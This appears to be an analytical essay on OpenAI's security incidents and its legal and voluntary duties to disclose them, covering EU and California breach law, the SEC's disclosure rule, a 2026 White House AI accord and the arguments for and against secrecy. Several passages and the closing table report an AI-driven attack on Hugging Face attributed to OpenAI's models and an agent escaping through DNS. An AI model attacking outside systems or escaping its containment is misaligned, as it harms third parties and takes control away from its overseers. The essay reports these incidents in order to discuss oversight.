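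Staff messages contain names and opinions, and may mention an illness or a dispute with a manager. OpenAI now has an Irish subsidiary, so a similar break-in could expose information about staff in Europe. If the intruder read only technical discussions with names attached, OpenAI could reasonably argue that the risk to those people was low. If the intruder read about an employee's health, OpenAI would probably have to tell the regulator and might have to tell the employee. Any duty to disclose would come from the exposure of personal details, and OpenAI would not have to reveal the loss of a training method.

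California's ordinary breach law is narrower. It requires companies to notify residents when an unauthorised person acquires certain kinds of unencrypted personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number, or login details for an online account. Technical discussions would not normally qualify. If someone had posted an employee's Social Security number in the channel, OpenAI would have to notify that employee, but it would not have to describe what else the intruder had read.

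### If OpenAI were a listed company

In July 2023, after the break-in, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, adopted a disclosure rule for listed companies. Once a company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, it must publicly describe "the material aspects of the nature, scope, and timing" of the incident within four business days. It cannot unreasonably delay deciding whether an incident is material.

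The SEC's rule covers information on systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so a break-in to Slack would count. It has no exception for trade secrets and does not require that anyone was hurt. When the SEC adopted the rule, it cited harm to a company's competitiveness as an example of a material effect.

OpenAI might have had to disclose the 2023 break-in, depending on what the intruder copied, which is not publicly known. A few remarks about GPT-4's size would probably not have mattered to investors, but a full explanation of how OpenAI had trained its newest product might have. Investors were paying partly for OpenAI's lead, and such an explanation could have helped a competitor catch up.

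OpenAI would first decide for itself whether the breach was material. Judging by its executives' reasons in 2023, they might have decided that it wasn't, but they would have had to defend that decision if the SEC or shareholders challenged it. The company could also leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response, and the US attorney general could allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

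Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Until then, OpenAI is a private company and has no duty to file the kind of breach notice that listed companies file.

### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They promised to control how their models behave, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

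That wording fits the July escape much better than the 2023 break-in, in which a person stole information from the company. The auditor will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An auditor who examined the systems around the models broadly could find weaknesses that a human intruder could also use. The accord does not require the company to tell the public about a theft.

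On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also promised to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then to review their compliance. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

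Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the companies will choose their own auditors and that the accord does not specify a testing method. An auditor who depends on OpenAI for future work may hesitate to criticise it, and two companies could pass very different tests. The minimum standards could make the tests more consistent if the companies agree on common ones and publish them.

OpenAI already has a board committee for safety and security, so the auditor is probably the more useful addition. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. An outside audit could give the directors information that does not come from the executives they oversee.

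### How much a company should reveal

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) argues that developers of advanced AI largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents, and that Congress should replace voluntary practices with enforceable standards. The 2023 breach supports this argument, because OpenAI's spokespeople could defend the company's security for more than a year while the public did not know about it. Customers and officials cannot judge such assurances without some record of failures.

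Other companies can also use disclosed information to defend themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI said it was publishing its early findings "to help defenders understand what happened" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). Clement Delangue of Hugging Face argued that no company could solve AI safety by "working in secret".

The case for secrecy is strongest for defences that are still in use. If OpenAI published what triggers its theft alarms, a thief could keep his downloads small enough to avoid setting them off. Announcing a break-in can also alert the intruder that the company has detected it, giving him time to destroy evidence. And if every discovery leads to bad publicity, executives may be less eager to look for break-ins.

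Companies can warn of a weakness without telling attackers how to exploit it. In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies urged organisations to replace some of their encryption quickly, but withheld details of the weaknesses that AI had found. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "No, we can't give you all the details yet" (quoted in The Standard's *US tech companies tell organizations to migrate to advanced encryption*). The companies had good reason to wait, because many organisations were still using the vulnerable encryption.

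OpenAI had less reason to stay silent in 2023, because a short announcement after it fixed the weakness would hardly have helped another attacker.

Confidential reports to government are a reasonable compromise for more sensitive details, but they put many companies' weaknesses in one place, which would attract spies. To limit this danger, SB 53 restricts officials' access to reports about the internal use of models. Confidential reports let officials check a company's claims, but the public has to trust those officials to act on what they learn.

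### From silence to public reports

OpenAI published far more about its security failures in 2026 than it had in 2023. But in most cases, someone outside the company had already revealed the problem or was about to.

| Incident | How the public learned of it | What prompted the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to staff messages, 2023 | The New York Times, July 2024 | Two anonymous sources spoke to the paper |
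| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's statement of 21 July | Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier and gone to law enforcement |
| Hacktron's break-in, July 2026 | Press reports in September | The researchers described it to reporters |
| Takeover of a German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters, September | OpenAI confirmed it after the reports |
| Agent's escape through DNS, 20 September | OpenAI's statement of 25 September | No known outside revelation, but OpenAI was already under scrutiny |
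| Hidden recorder, found 30 September | Criminal case in October | OpenAI had told the FBI, which made an arrest |

OpenAI deserves some credit for its July statement. Hugging Face had not identified the attacker, and OpenAI named its own models the day after it made the connection. But it would have been very risky to hide its role from a victim that had already gone to law enforcement. In 2023 the only known victim was OpenAI itself, so the company could decide alone whether to tell anyone else.

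The September escape is better evidence that OpenAI had become more open. OpenAI could probably have kept it quiet, but published an account within five days. The recorder case also shows a change, because this time the company went to the FBI. Neither case closely matches the 2023 breach, though, since one involved a misbehaving model and the other led to an arrest that would have become public anyway. None of the 2026 disclosures in the table began with OpenAI volunteering that an outsider had stolen its secrets.
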